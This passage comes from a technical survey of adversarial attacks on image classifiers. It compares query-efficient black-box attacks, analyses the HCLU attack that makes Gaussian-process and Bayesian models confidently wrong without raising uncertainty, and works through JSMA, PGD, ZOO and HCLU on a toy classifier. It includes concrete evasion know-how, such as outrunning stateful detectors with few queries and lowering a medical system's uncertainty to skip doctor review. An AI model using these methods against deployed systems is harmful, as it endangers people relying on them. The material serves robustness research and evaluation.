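4. Take a step in that direction, halving it until the model misclassifies the image, and return to step 1.

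The attack has an adversarial example from the start, and more queries make the perturbation smaller. The table gives the median L2 size for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |
| Boundary Attack (an earlier label-only method), untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |

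HopSkipJump's median untargeted perturbation after 20,000 queries is smaller than ZOO's average of 1.20 after 384,000, even though ZOO had access to every class score. This suggests that ZOO used the extra information poorly, although the models and image sizes differ, and a median isn't directly comparable with an average. Targeted attacks with HopSkipJump remained much harder, partly because they started from an unrelated photograph of the target class.

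### Query counts in 2025 and 2026

Square Attack was still a standard baseline in 2026. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, compared it with their own attack, RIBA, and with SimBA, which changes an image along one random direction at a time. RIBA trains a small network for each image to predict how well a perturbation will work, and uses these predictions to choose what to try next. Its reward is ZOO's log-probability gap without κ. On a CIFAR-10 model with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the three attacks performed as follows:

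| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 99.81% | 233 | 116 |
| Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |

RIBA saves queries by doing more computation on the attacker's own machine, running 160 training updates for each query. On ImageNet, RIBA's median number of queries was 22.5% lower against a vision transformer, but its average was slightly higher than Square Attack's. Square Attack averaged 221 queries on Inception-v3, close to the 197 reported in its original paper.

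Gradient estimates remain useful to an attacker who wants small perturbations. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) tested a newer zeroth-order method against Square Attack on 100 images from each of three datasets. Both attacks always succeeded on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the zeroth-order method produced much smaller perturbations. On ImageNet its perturbations were also smaller, but it failed on some images, while Square Attack always succeeded.

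*Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) returns to surrogate models, which ZOO was meant to make unnecessary, but trains a small one for each image it attacks, using the target's answers on that image and 299 similar ones. It then runs a white-box attack on the surrogate. If the result doesn't fool the target, the method adds it to the training data, narrows the search region and tries again. The paper proves that the attack succeeds within a fixed number of rounds under certain assumptions, including that the surrogate learns to reproduce the target's answers on all the training images. The method can work with labels alone.

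Attacks that use a model's scores still need far fewer queries than attacks that use only its labels. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence against score-based attacks, puts the numbers at dozens for score-based attacks and thousands for label-only ones.

Using fewer queries saves money and makes an attack harder to notice, because a service can look for long runs of similar images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a detector that recognised attacks after an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. The tests covered five attacks, including Square Attack and HopSkipJump, with 20 images per attack. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 20 queries would have stopped at least half of RIBA's successful attacks. On ImageNet, Square Attack's median of 11 queries against ResNet-50 is well below the detector's average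 of 45, so many attacks could succeed before the detector reacted.

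## How does the high-confidence low-uncertainty attack make a model wrong and sure?

JSMA, PGD and ZOO look for an input that the model misclassifies, regardless of how uncertain the model is about it. Some models estimate their uncertainty for every prediction. If adversarial examples made these models unusually uncertain, an operator could stop most attacks by rejecting uncertain predictions. HCLU tests this defence by looking for the smallest perturbation that makes the model wrong, confident, and no more uncertain than it was about the original input.

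### Why uncertainty seemed a promising defence

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight, where an ordinary network has one fixed number. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (Grezes, 2023) traces these networks back to David MacKay's work in 1992. To classify an input, a developer draws several sets of weights from the distributions and runs the network with each set. The prediction is the average of the resulting probabilities, and their variance measures uncertainty.

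Suppose five runs give probabilities of 0.96, 0.94, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.93 for a class. The mean is 0.95 and the variance is 0.0002. If the runs give 0.99, 0.20, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.81, the mean is 0.60 and the variance is 0.14. Confidence and uncertainty can also both be low. If every run of a two-class model gives 0.50, its confidence is the lowest possible but the variance is zero.

An approximation that takes less computation uses dropout, which switches off random neurons so that repeated runs of one network give different answers. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) measured uncertainty in this way on MNIST, using adversarial examples from JSMA and from the basic iterative method, a forerunner of PGD. The adversarial examples had a different distribution of uncertainty from both ordinary images and images with random noise of the same size. However, two distributions can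 differ and still overlap too much for a threshold to separate individual images. Grosse and colleagues cite several other studies that found differences in uncertainty under FGSM, and one by Li and Gal (2017) that found them even for high-confidence adversarial examples.

Attacks are usually explained as pushing an input away from the training data, where a good Bayesian model should be uncertain. A Gaussian process classifier is convenient for testing this explanation because its uncertainty depends directly on how close an input is to the training data.

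### How a Gaussian process classifier works

A Gaussian process classifier keeps its training examples and compares each new input with all of them. It makes the comparison with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

k(x, x′) = exp( −‖x − x′‖₂² / 2ℓ² )

The kernel equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly it falls.

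With two classes, A and B, the model estimates a score that is negative for A and positive for B. Let K be the table of kernel values between all pairs of training examples, k the list of kernel values between the new input and each training example, and y the list of labels, written as −1 or +1. The estimated score has

mean = kᵀ K⁻¹ y

variance = k(x, x) − kᵀ K⁻¹ k

The mean is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. The variance is its maximum value, k(x, x), minus an amount that depends on how close the training examples are to x. These are the formulas for regression, which treat the labels as exact scores. A real classifier has only the labels, so it must estimate the scores behind them, often with the Laplace approximation. The regression formulas are enough to show how the attack works.

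A simple case has one feature, a length scale of 1, and two training examples, one from class A at x = 0 and one from class B at x = 2. The kernel value between them is exp(−2), or 0.135, and the mean simplifies to 1.157 × (k(x, 2) − k(x, 0)). The model computes the probability of class B as Φ(mean / √(1 + variance)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| x | Mean | Variance | Probability of class B |
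|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | −0.65 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

At x = 5 both kernel values are close to zero, so almost nothing is subtracted from the maximum variance of 1, and the mean returns close to zero. Far from the data, the mean and variance therefore both indicate uncertainty, as the defence requires.

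But the variance is the same at 0.5 and at 1.5. It depends on how close the training examples are, not on their class, although in a real classifier the labels do have some effect. An attacker can therefore keep the variance low by moving an input from class A close to the training data for class B. The variance also depends on the length scale. With ℓ = 2 and the same training data, the variance at x = 3 falls from 0.63 to 0.15.

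### What simple thresholds caught

Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, tested the defence on Gaussian process classifiers for four two-class tasks: spam emails, malicious PDF files, and the MNIST digits 1 versus 9 and 3 versus 8. They took the range that covered 95% of the score means and variances for unaltered test data, and rejected any input outside it. They did not tune these thresholds. The table gives the percentage of inputs rejected, with attacks made on an ordinary neural network and then transferred:

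| Task | Unaltered | JSMA | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 0.4 | Carlini-Wagner L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 8.1% | 100% | 5.9% | 100% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, 1 versus 9 | 8.9% | 31.3% | 3.7% | 100% | 0.2% |
| MNIST, 3 versus 8 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Malware | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |

According to the paper's abstract, even unoptimised thresholds reject adversarial examples in many scenarios. This fairly describes the spam results, at least for attacks that make large changes. On the other tasks, the thresholds often rejected a larger share of unaltered inputs than of altered ones.

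These percentages include altered inputs that the Gaussian process still classified correctly, which makes some of the failures look worse than they were. It remained about 95% accurate or better on malware under the transferred attacks, and it correctly classified 99.8% of the Carlini-Wagner examples for 1 versus 9, so in both cases there were few errors for a threshold to catch.

On 3 versus 8, the thresholds did fail. They rejected none of the Carlini-Wagner examples, although the classifier got only 54% of them right. A likely reason is that the average score for unaltered images had a magnitude of only about 0.00000001. The sign of such a small score can still be correct, and the classifier was 94.4% accurate on unaltered images. But its probabilities must have been practically 50% before any attack, so it would have been about equally unsure of every image, and its uncertainty couldn't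 be used to pick out adversarial examples.

Grosse and colleagues also suggest that the RBF kernel may explain why Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack was so hard to detect. The kernel measures similarity by L2 distance. The attack minimises that distance, so its perturbations change the kernel values very little.

They also built versions of FGSM and JSMA that attack a Gaussian process directly by following the gradient of the score's mean. These versions ignore the variance because only a change in the sign of the mean can move the probability across 0.5. They therefore did not test the thresholds against an attack designed to keep uncertainty normal.

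### The attacker's problem

HCLU makes this attempt. In their 2018 paper, Grosse and colleagues state the problem as follows:

minimise ‖δ‖₂

subject to confidence(x + δ) > 0.95

and uncertainty(x + δ) ≤ uncertainty(x)

Here confidence means the probability of the wrong class. To see what each condition adds, suppose that the original input in the small example is at 0.5, in class A, with a variance of 0.18. The highest probability of class B for any input in this example is about 0.84, so let the attacker aim for 0.70 instead of 0.95.

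| The attacker requires | New x | L2 size of δ | Probability of class B | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | Just above 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Confidence above 0.70 | 1.44 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Confidence above 0.70, no rise in variance | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

A detector that rejected any variance above the original 0.18 would catch the adversarial examples at distances 1 and 1.44, but not the one at 1.50. Meeting the confidence condition adds 0.44 to the distance, and keeping the variance down as well adds another 0.06.

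HCLU is a constrained optimisation, so it searches for an example that meets both conditions, rather than running an ordinary attack many times and keeping the results that are confident and certain. In this example, a minimum-norm attack that accepts any error would stop just above 1 every time, so filtering its results would leave nothing.

### Solving it, in the paper and in the toolbox

The search needs the model's confidence and uncertainty to change smoothly with the input. According to Smith and Gal, the uncertainty of a Bayesian neural network is far from smooth. Citing this work, Grosse and colleagues therefore attacked a Gaussian process as a surrogate for the Bayesian network.

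The original HCLU paper reports solving the problem with L-BFGS-B, using SciPy, a scientific library for Python. L-BFGS-B estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. It can keep each feature within fixed bounds, but it cannot by itself enforce a condition on the model's output. An implementation has to turn such conditions into penalties or use another algorithm that accepts them directly.

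In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, *conf* sets the required confidence, which is 0.95 by default, as in the paper, and *min_val* and *max_val* keep the features in range. The highest uncertainty allowed is the original uncertainty multiplied by *unc_increase*, so a value of 1 reproduces the paper's condition. The default is 100, which in the small example would raise the limit from 0.18 to 18, although the variance can never exceed 1. More generally, if the toolbox measures the variance of the score, the default limit has no effect unless the original variance is below 1% of its maximum. With the default, the attack therefore usually requires high confidence but not low uncertainty.

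Another difficulty is that the attack can move points away from all the data instead of towards the other class. This happens to some of the points in *Gaussian Process Classification with GPy*, one of the toolbox's example notebooks. The notebook trains a classifier on 100 points that form two interlocking crescents, then attacks 10 new points with a required confidence of 0.75 and the default limit on uncertainty.

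The same thing happens in the small example if the original input is at −0.5. Moving left from there raises the score, because the input becomes less similar to the class A example at 0. A search that follows the slope therefore goes left, away from class B. The score approaches zero but never becomes positive, so the probability of class B stays below 0.5 however far the search goes (it is 0.496 at x = −3), even though a confident error exists at x = 1.44. According to the notebook, many PGD attempts on the same classifier also fail for this reason.

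Setting *unc_increase* to 0.9 forces the examples to stay closer to the training data. In the small example, moving left from −0.5 raises the variance, so a strict limit would rule out that route. The limit still provides no direct information about where the other class is, and a search that uses only local slopes could get stuck.

### Results on the Gaussian process

Grosse and colleagues used five two-class tasks: spam, the MNIST pairs 1 versus 9 and 3 versus 8, and two pairs from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They trained each Gaussian process on only 750 examples, because doubling the number of examples multiplies the computation needed to invert K by about eight.

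HCLU made the classifier wrong in every case, but often fell just short of its own confidence threshold, reaching about 0.948 instead of 0.95. The 100% success rate therefore counts all misclassifications, including those that didn't meet every condition. The shortfall is too small to matter in practice.

To see what the uncertainty condition added, they ran the attack with and without it. The table gives the average perturbation per feature:

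| Task | Confidence condition only | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| MNIST, 1 versus 9 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| MNIST, 3 versus 8 | 0.029 | 0.030 |
| Fashion-MNIST, sandals versus sneakers | About the same | 0.019 |
| Fashion-MNIST, trousers versus ankle boots | About the same | 0.194 |

Grosse and colleagues were surprised that the sizes were so similar. One possible explanation is that variance pulls the probability towards 0.5 in the formula, so a Gaussian process can only be very confident if the mean is large compared with the variance. An attack that requires 95% confidence therefore already favours inputs with low variance.

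Adding the second condition still produced examples with lower uncertainty than the confidence condition alone on every task except trousers versus ankle boots, where uncertainty was within 1% of its original value. The perturbations also changed slightly different features, so Grosse and colleagues conclude that confidence and uncertainty depend on somewhat different features of the input.

It is less clear whether all of these inputs count as adversarial examples. Grosse and colleagues report that almost all the altered images they show look similar to the originals, but they chose the examples with the smallest perturbations and did not test how people would classify them. If the sizes in the table are root-mean-square changes per pixel, 0.053 corresponds to an L2 size of about 1.5 for a whole image and 0.194 to about 5.4. A change of 5.4 has the same L2 size as turning about 30 pixels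 from black to white, so a person would probably notice it.

### Transfer to Bayesian neural networks

Grosse and colleagues then tested the HCLU examples on three other models: a Gaussian process trained on different data, an ordinary neural network and a Bayesian neural network. Accuracy fell considerably on all of them. Examples from Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, used for comparison, transferred less well, leaving accuracies between 50% and more than 90%.

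On unaltered data and on the Carlini-Wagner examples, the Bayesian network's uncertainty was generally low when the network was right and high when it was wrong. However, the network misclassified many of the HCLU examples with high confidence and low uncertainty, and it had low confidence in some that it classified correctly. Rejecting uncertain predictions would therefore have let many of the errors through and discarded some of the correct answers.

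The attack kept uncertainty low on a Gaussian process, and uncertainty was often low on the Bayesian network too, even though the attack never used that network's weights or outputs. Grosse and colleagues infer that the two kinds of model learn similar features for confidence and uncertainty. An attacker with white-box access to the Bayesian network would have more information, but the network's rough uncertainty surface might make the search harder.

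The comparison between the attacks is less informative because the baseline's κ of 0.7 required much less confidence than HCLU did. This setting, rather than the uncertainty condition, may explain some of the difference in the Bayesian network's confidence. Running HCLU without the uncertainty condition and transferring those examples would have better tested what the condition contributes.

### Can uncertainty still be a defence?

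Grosse and colleagues conclude from these results that confidence and uncertainty measures "cannot be used as a defense". The evidence supports the narrower claim that a threshold on these measures does not reliably stop an attacker who takes them into account. A few small tasks are enough to support this claim because each one is a counterexample.

The broader conclusion would need more evidence. All five tasks have two classes, and a model with many classes might behave differently. Every HCLU example came from one type of surrogate, trained on 750 examples. The paper presents the Bayesian network's results as histograms, normalised separately for correct and wrong predictions. It does not report what share of adversarial examples a threshold would catch at a given false-alarm rate. A defence that catches half of them, or forces the attacker to make larger changes, could still be useful.

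A theoretical paper from the same year, *Idealised Bayesian Neural Networks Cannot Have Adversarial Examples*, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Yarin Gal and Lewis Smith consider a network that has perfect uncertainty about everything unlike its training data, and whose training data cover the inputs it should recognise. Such a network is never both wrong and sure, because a perturbation either moves an image away from the data, which makes the network uncertain, or leaves it among the data, where the network classifies it correctly.

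This argument and the HCLU results are compatible, because real networks only approximate the ideal. Gal and Smith proposed an attack that, as Grosse and colleagues describe it, finds "garbage" examples in pockets of a Bayesian network's uncertainty. The Gaussian process falls short in a different way. Its uncertainty rises with distance from the data, but with an RBF kernel on raw pixels, distance means L2 distance. An altered picture of a sandal can be close to pictures of sneakers by this measure and still look like a sandal to a person. In practice, it therefore matters whether a model's measure of similarity matches the one the task requires, and a theorem about ideal networks can't establish that for a real one.

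### Proving a limit instead of setting a threshold

Gaussian processes offer another kind of defence. Their predictions change smoothly, so researchers can prove how far an attacker has to move an input. *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (2019) builds on high-confidence adversarial examples and adds the requirement that the model also classified the original input confidently. It then derives a lower bound on the perturbation such an attack needs.

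In the small example, the model gives class A a probability of 0.70 or more only up to about x = 0.56 on the side nearer to class B, and it gives class B a probability that high only from about x = 1.44. No attack can therefore turn a confident A into a confident B with a perturbation smaller than 0.88. This minimum doesn't apply to an input that starts at 0.9, but the model is already unsure there, so an operator could reject the input.

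*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* gives an algorithm that computes the lowest and highest class probabilities anywhere in a region around a given test input. The algorithm splits the region into smaller parts and bounds the probability in each, and it is guaranteed to come within a chosen tolerance of the true values in a finite number of steps. If the lowest probability for the correct class is above one half, no attack, including HCLU, can succeed within that region. Running HCLU cannot provide this guarantee, because a successful attack shows only that one perturbation works and a failed attack does not prove that the region is safe.

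### Later detectors and attacks

Later work on neural networks supports the view that uncertainty is useful mainly when the model is already close to changing its answer. Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, used dropout to estimate uncertainty on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They separated epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited training data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise that more data would not remove. Uncertainty followed attack strength closely only in a low-confidence range where the perturbation was starting to affect the predicted class.

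Another measure worked better where the model was confident, which is where an HCLU example is designed to fall. This measure compares the activations in the network's last hidden layer with those typical of the predicted class. Combining all the measures gave an area under the ROC curve of up to 99%, so the detector ranked a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random ordinary image up to 99% of the time.

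The attacks in that test were FGSM, the basic iterative method, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, which searches for the nearest class boundary. None of them is designed to evade the detector, so the 99% figure has the same weakness as the 2017 thresholds. An attacker could add the new measure to HCLU as a third condition. This would probably require a larger perturbation, but how much larger would have to be tested.

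Tuna and colleagues also describe attacks guided by uncertainty. Liu and colleagues estimated epistemic uncertainty from a network's activations and used it to construct a single perturbation that works on many images. Tuna and colleagues had already proposed several iterative attacks based on a model's epistemic uncertainty. An attacker can thus use the estimates that a defender computes to detect attacks to choose the direction of a perturbation.

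Another approach builds the low confidence into the network. Grezes multiplies each neuron's output by a Gaussian function that falls towards zero as the neuron's input moves away from a centre, so the neuron responds only in a limited region, similar to the way an RBF kernel loses influence with distance. On MNIST, these networks were always less confident than ordinary ones about images altered by FGSM, and they remained accurate on real images. Grezes reports limitations against Carlini-Wagner and PGD attacks on a harder task, recognising spoken commands. The Gaussian is most useful against perturbations that move the input a long way, and Carlini and Wagner's attack keeps perturbations small.

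An attacker can also target the uncertainty estimate itself. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues point out that machine learning systems can use uncertainty estimates in their decisions, and that the tolerance for error is small in areas such as medical diagnosis and autonomous driving. Suppose that a hospital's system sends uncertain scans to a doctor. An attacker can lower the system's uncertainty about a misclassified scan so that no doctor reviews it, or raise its uncertainty about many correctly classified scans to overwhelm the doctors with unnecessary reviews. Neither attack changes the predicted class, so an evaluation that counts only such changes would miss both.

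## What do the four attacks do to the same small classifier?

With only four features, it is possible to work out by hand what each attack does. Let the features be a, b, c and d, each between 0 and 1, and let the classifier compute the score

z = 4a + 2b − c + d − 2

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns the score z into the probability of the correct class, and the other class has the remaining probability. All four features start at 0.5, so z = 1 and the correct class has a probability of 0.73. The attacker must bring z below 0, where the wrong class becomes more probable.

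The score is linear, so its gradient is (4, 2, −1, 1) everywhere. The score has no local peaks where an attack could get stuck, and its slopes never change sign. The attacks still give different results, mostly because they solve different problems.

### One gradient, three directions

*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* describes the measure of size as a layer that reshapes the gradient before each step. For L∞ and L2, this produces PGD's two kinds of step. For L0, the layer keeps only the sign of the largest entry. An attacker who wants to lower z moves against the gradient:

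| Measure | Direction of the step | Fall in z | Size at which z reaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (−1, −1, 1, −1) | 8 per unit of L∞ size | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| L2 | (−0.85, −0.43, 0.21, −0.21) | √22 = 4.69 per unit of L2 size | 1/√22 = 0.213 |
| L0 | (−1, 0, 0, 0) | 4 per unit of change in a | One feature, lowered by 0.25 |

The L∞ figure comes from a formula in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) that divides the absolute value of the score by the sum of the absolute weights. For L2, the divisor is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. The two classes tie at these distances, so a successful attack has to move the input very slightly further.

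### PGD moves every feature

L∞ PGD lowers a, b and d and raises c, all by the same amount. With ε = 0.10 it reaches (0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4), where z = 0.2 and the classifier is still correct. With ε = 0.15 it reaches (0.35, 0.35, 0.65, 0.35), where z = −0.2 and the wrong class has a probability of 0.55.

With a step size of 0.05, the successful attack takes three steps from the original input, and each step lowers z by 0.4. From a random start it takes at most six steps, because no feature needs to change by more than 0.3. FGSM reaches the same point in one step.

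PGD fails at 0.10 because no perturbation with an L∞ size below 0.125 can change the prediction. For a neural network, there is usually no formula for this minimum to check the result against.

### JSMA changes one feature or fails

JSMA's result depends on whether the attacker chooses to increase or decrease features. With derivatives of the probabilities, the saliency maps give these scores for the wrong class:

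| Feature | Derivative of the wrong class's probability | Increasing map | Decreasing map |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −0.79 | 0 | 0.62 |
| b | −0.39 | 0 | 0.15 |
| c | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 |
| d | −0.20 | 0 | 0.04 |

The decreasing map selects a. With θ = −1, the attack lowers a to 0, the end of its range, and z falls to −1, so changing one feature is enough. With θ = −0.1, the attack selects a three times in a row and stops at a = 0.2, where z = −0.2. It still changes only a, but by 0.3 instead of 0.5.

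The increasing map can only select c. Raising c to 1 brings z down to 0.5, where no feature has a score above zero, so the attack stops without an error. An evaluator who ran only this version would record a failure on an input where the other version succeeds in one round. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* uses a modified map that doesn't require the attacker to choose a direction. Here, that map would lower a.

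Searching over pairs of features, as Papernot and colleagues did on MNIST, makes the result slightly worse. The best decreasing pair is a and b, so the attack sets both to 0, although changing one would be enough. The increasing version cannot start, because raising c together with any other feature does not make the wrong class more probable.

If JSMA uses logits, the result also depends on how the developer defines them. Logits of z/2 and −z/2 give the probabilities above, and the attack works as described. Logits of z and 0 give the same probabilities, but the wrong class's logit is constant, so its derivative is zero. Every score is therefore zero, and JSMA changes nothing. PGD and ZOO are unaffected because they use the probabilities or the difference between the logits.

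### ZOO recovers the weights from eight queries

A ZOO attacker sees only the two probabilities. The gap between their logarithms is

log 0.731 − log 0.269 = 1.00

which is exactly z. To estimate the derivative for a, ZOO queries the classifier with a at 0.5001 and 0.4999. The gap is 1.0004 in one case and 0.9996 in the other, and dividing the difference by 0.0002 gives 4. Six more queries give the other three weights. The attacker now knows the whole model, since the score at the starting point also reveals the constant −2. For a linear score, five queries would have been enough: one at the starting point and one for each feature.

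This depends on the service returning precise probabilities. If it rounds them to three decimal places, the two queries that vary a both return 0.731, so the estimated weight is 0. With h = 0.1, the rounded probabilities are 0.802 and 0.646, which give an estimate of 3.99.

ZOO then minimises the squared L2 size plus a penalty on the score. With λ for the constant that earlier formulas call c, the objective is

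‖δ‖₂² + λ · max(z, 0)

While z is positive, the two terms balance at δ = −(λ/2) × (4, 2, −1, 1), where z = 1 − 11λ. If λ is 0.05, the search settles at z = 0.45 and the attack fails. Once λ reaches 1/11, the minimum lies on the boundary, at (0.318, 0.409, 0.545, 0.455). The change to the input then has an L2 size of 0.213, the smallest that reaches the boundary. A search that stops just past this point has found an adversarial example, which the classifier mislabels with a confidence barely above 50%.

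### HCLU goes well past the boundary

HCLU must make the classifier confident in the wrong class. For 80% confidence, z must fall to −log 4 = −1.386. The smallest L2 change that achieves this is (1 + 1.386)/√22 = 0.509, more than twice the distance to the boundary.

The usual 95% confidence threshold is barely reachable for this classifier, because the lowest score any input can have is −3, which corresponds to a confidence of 95.3%. Reaching 95% takes an L2 change of 0.973, with a and b at 0, c at 0.97 and d at 0.03.

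HCLU also requires that uncertainty not rise. This classifier returns a probability but no separate estimate of how uncertain that probability is, so that condition can't be applied here. Only the confidence condition remains, and ZOO with κ = 1.386 would arrive at the same input. The example therefore shows how much the input must change to reach high confidence, but not how much it must change to keep uncertainty low.

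### The best attack depends on the measure

| Attack | Perturbation of (a, b, c, d) | L0 | L2 | L∞ | Confidence in the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 0.15 | (−0.15, −0.15, 0.15, −0.15) | 4 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 55% |
| JSMA, decreasing, θ = −1 | (−0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 73% |
| ZOO | (−0.18, −0.09, 0.05, −0.05) | 4 | 0.213 | 0.182 | Just over 50% |
| HCLU, 80% confidence | (−0.43, −0.22, 0.11, −0.11) | 4 | 0.509 | 0.434 | 80% |

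Each attack does best on the quantity it was built to optimise: PGD changes the input least in L∞ norm, JSMA changes the fewest features, ZOO changes the input least in L2 norm, and HCLU produces the examples that the classifier labels with the highest confidence.

An evaluator could make any of the four attacks look like the only one that works. If the perturbation is limited to an L∞ size of 0.15, only PGD's example qualifies. With an L2 limit of 0.25, only ZOO's does, and with a limit of one changed feature, only JSMA's does. If an adversarial example must have a confidence of at least 80%, only HCLU's qualifies.

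The choice of distance measure can also change which model looks more robust. A second classifier has the score 2.2(a + b + c + d) − 3.4, which is also 1 at the starting point. Its boundary is 0.114 away by L∞ and 0.227 by L2, compared with 0.125 and 0.213 for the original, so it is easier to attack by L∞ and harder by L2.

Large models show the same effect. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences by their robustness over a range of perturbation budgets. The model that came first for L∞ perturbations came 13th for L0 and 16th for L2.

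### The attacks side by side

| Attack | Access | Goal | Measure of size | Output | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | Weights | A chosen wrong class with few changed features | L0 | An altered input, or a failure when it reaches the cap or runs out of features | The full Jacobian and a search over pairs in every round |
| PGD | Weights | The highest loss within ε | Usually L∞ | An input within the budget, whether or not it fools the model | A forward and a backward pass per step, multiplied by the number of restarts |
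| ZOO | Class scores | The smallest change that causes an error | L2 | The smallest successful perturbation found | Two queries for each derivative |
| HCLU | A Gaussian process classifier's parameters and training data | The smallest change that causes a confident error without raising uncertainty | L2 | A perturbation that meets, or nearly meets, both conditions | A constrained search on a model that becomes slow with more training data |

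### What a fair comparison holds equal

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask researchers to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities before testing a defence. They also warn that no attack is strongest against every model. Both points also apply to comparing attacks, as the small classifier shows.

All the attacks should use the same measure of size, which often requires changing some of them. PGD has an L2 version, and with an L2 budget just above 0.213 it finds the same adversarial example as ZOO. Grosse and colleagues note that HCLU could easily use another measure. JSMA is harder to convert because its method of choosing features is built around L0. Carlini and colleagues therefore suggest starting with different attacks for different measures, including PGD for L∞ and Carlini and Wagner's attack for L2.

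The attacks must also have the same limit on perturbation size. Without a limit, any attack can succeed on every input to this classifier, because setting a and b to 0 always puts z between −3 and −1. For unbounded attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting perturbation size rather than success rate.

A fixed-budget attack can also find a minimum perturbation size if the evaluator repeats it with different budgets. In the AttackBench study, Cinà and colleagues searched for the smallest ε at which each fixed-budget attack succeeded. On the small classifier, PGD fails at ε = 0.10 and succeeds at 0.15. Trying 0.1375 gives z = −0.1, and further trials would approach 0.125. Each trial runs the attack again, so its computation should count towards the total.

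Even with one measure, the choice of budget can change a ranking. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places. They ranked defences under a single suite of attacks, but a ranking of attacks at one budget has the same weakness, because one attack may succeed more often with very small perturbations and another with larger ones.

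A budget should also specify which features the attacker can change. Suppose feature a records something a malicious program must do to work, so the attacker cannot change it. The L∞ distance to the boundary then doubles to 0.25, and PGD with ε = 0.15 fails. JSMA must change two features, because lowering b to 0 only brings z to exactly 0.

Much of the difference in the results above comes from the attackers' goals. If HCLU required only a misclassification, it would find the same point as ZOO. If JSMA stopped as soon as the prediction changed, it would lower a by just over 0.25, and the L2 size of its perturbation would fall from 0.5 to about 0.25, the same as PGD's at the boundary. If every attack had to reach 80% confidence, PGD would need ε = 0.298 and JSMA would have to change a second feature.

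Access matters less in this example than usual, because after eight queries a black-box attacker knows as much about the classifier as a white-box attacker. In a neural network, the derivatives change with the input, so ZOO has to keep estimating them. A fair comparison either gives every attack the same access or counts the extra queries needed by attacks with less access.

The attacks also differ in how much computation they need. A PGD step takes two passes regardless of the number of features, while a full ZOO gradient takes 8 queries for this classifier and 1,568 for an MNIST image. AttackBench allows each attack a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per input. On MNIST, that is enough for 1,000 PGD steps but only one full ZOO gradient, though ZOO can update some features without estimating the gradient for the rest.

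Counting iterations is not enough to compare attacks fairly, because one iteration may contain two passes or many. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, point out that restarts and internal searches for good settings give some attacks an unfair advantage when the total number of passes is not limited. They also found that libraries often rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code.

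Counting passes is not enough to fully compare PGD and ZOO. An attacker can run backward passes on a private copy of a model at little expense, while queries to a commercial service cost money and risk detection. AttackBench and *Adversarial Frontiers* avoid this problem by testing only gradient-based attacks. Scionis and colleagues say that adding black-box attacks would require a more general unit for the resources an attack uses.

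## Does a failed attack show that a model is robust?

An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the budget, or because one exists and the search missed it. Both happened with the four-feature classifier. PGD failed at ε = 0.10 because no perturbation that small changes the prediction, while the version of JSMA that only increases features failed on an input where lowering one feature would have changed the prediction. An evaluator who knows only that the attack failed can't tell which of these happened.

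Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the model's true weakness and the weakness the attack finds. If adversarial examples exist for 90% of images and an attack finds them for 25%, the obscurity is 65 percentage points. The true weakness is usually unknown, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound on the obscurity.

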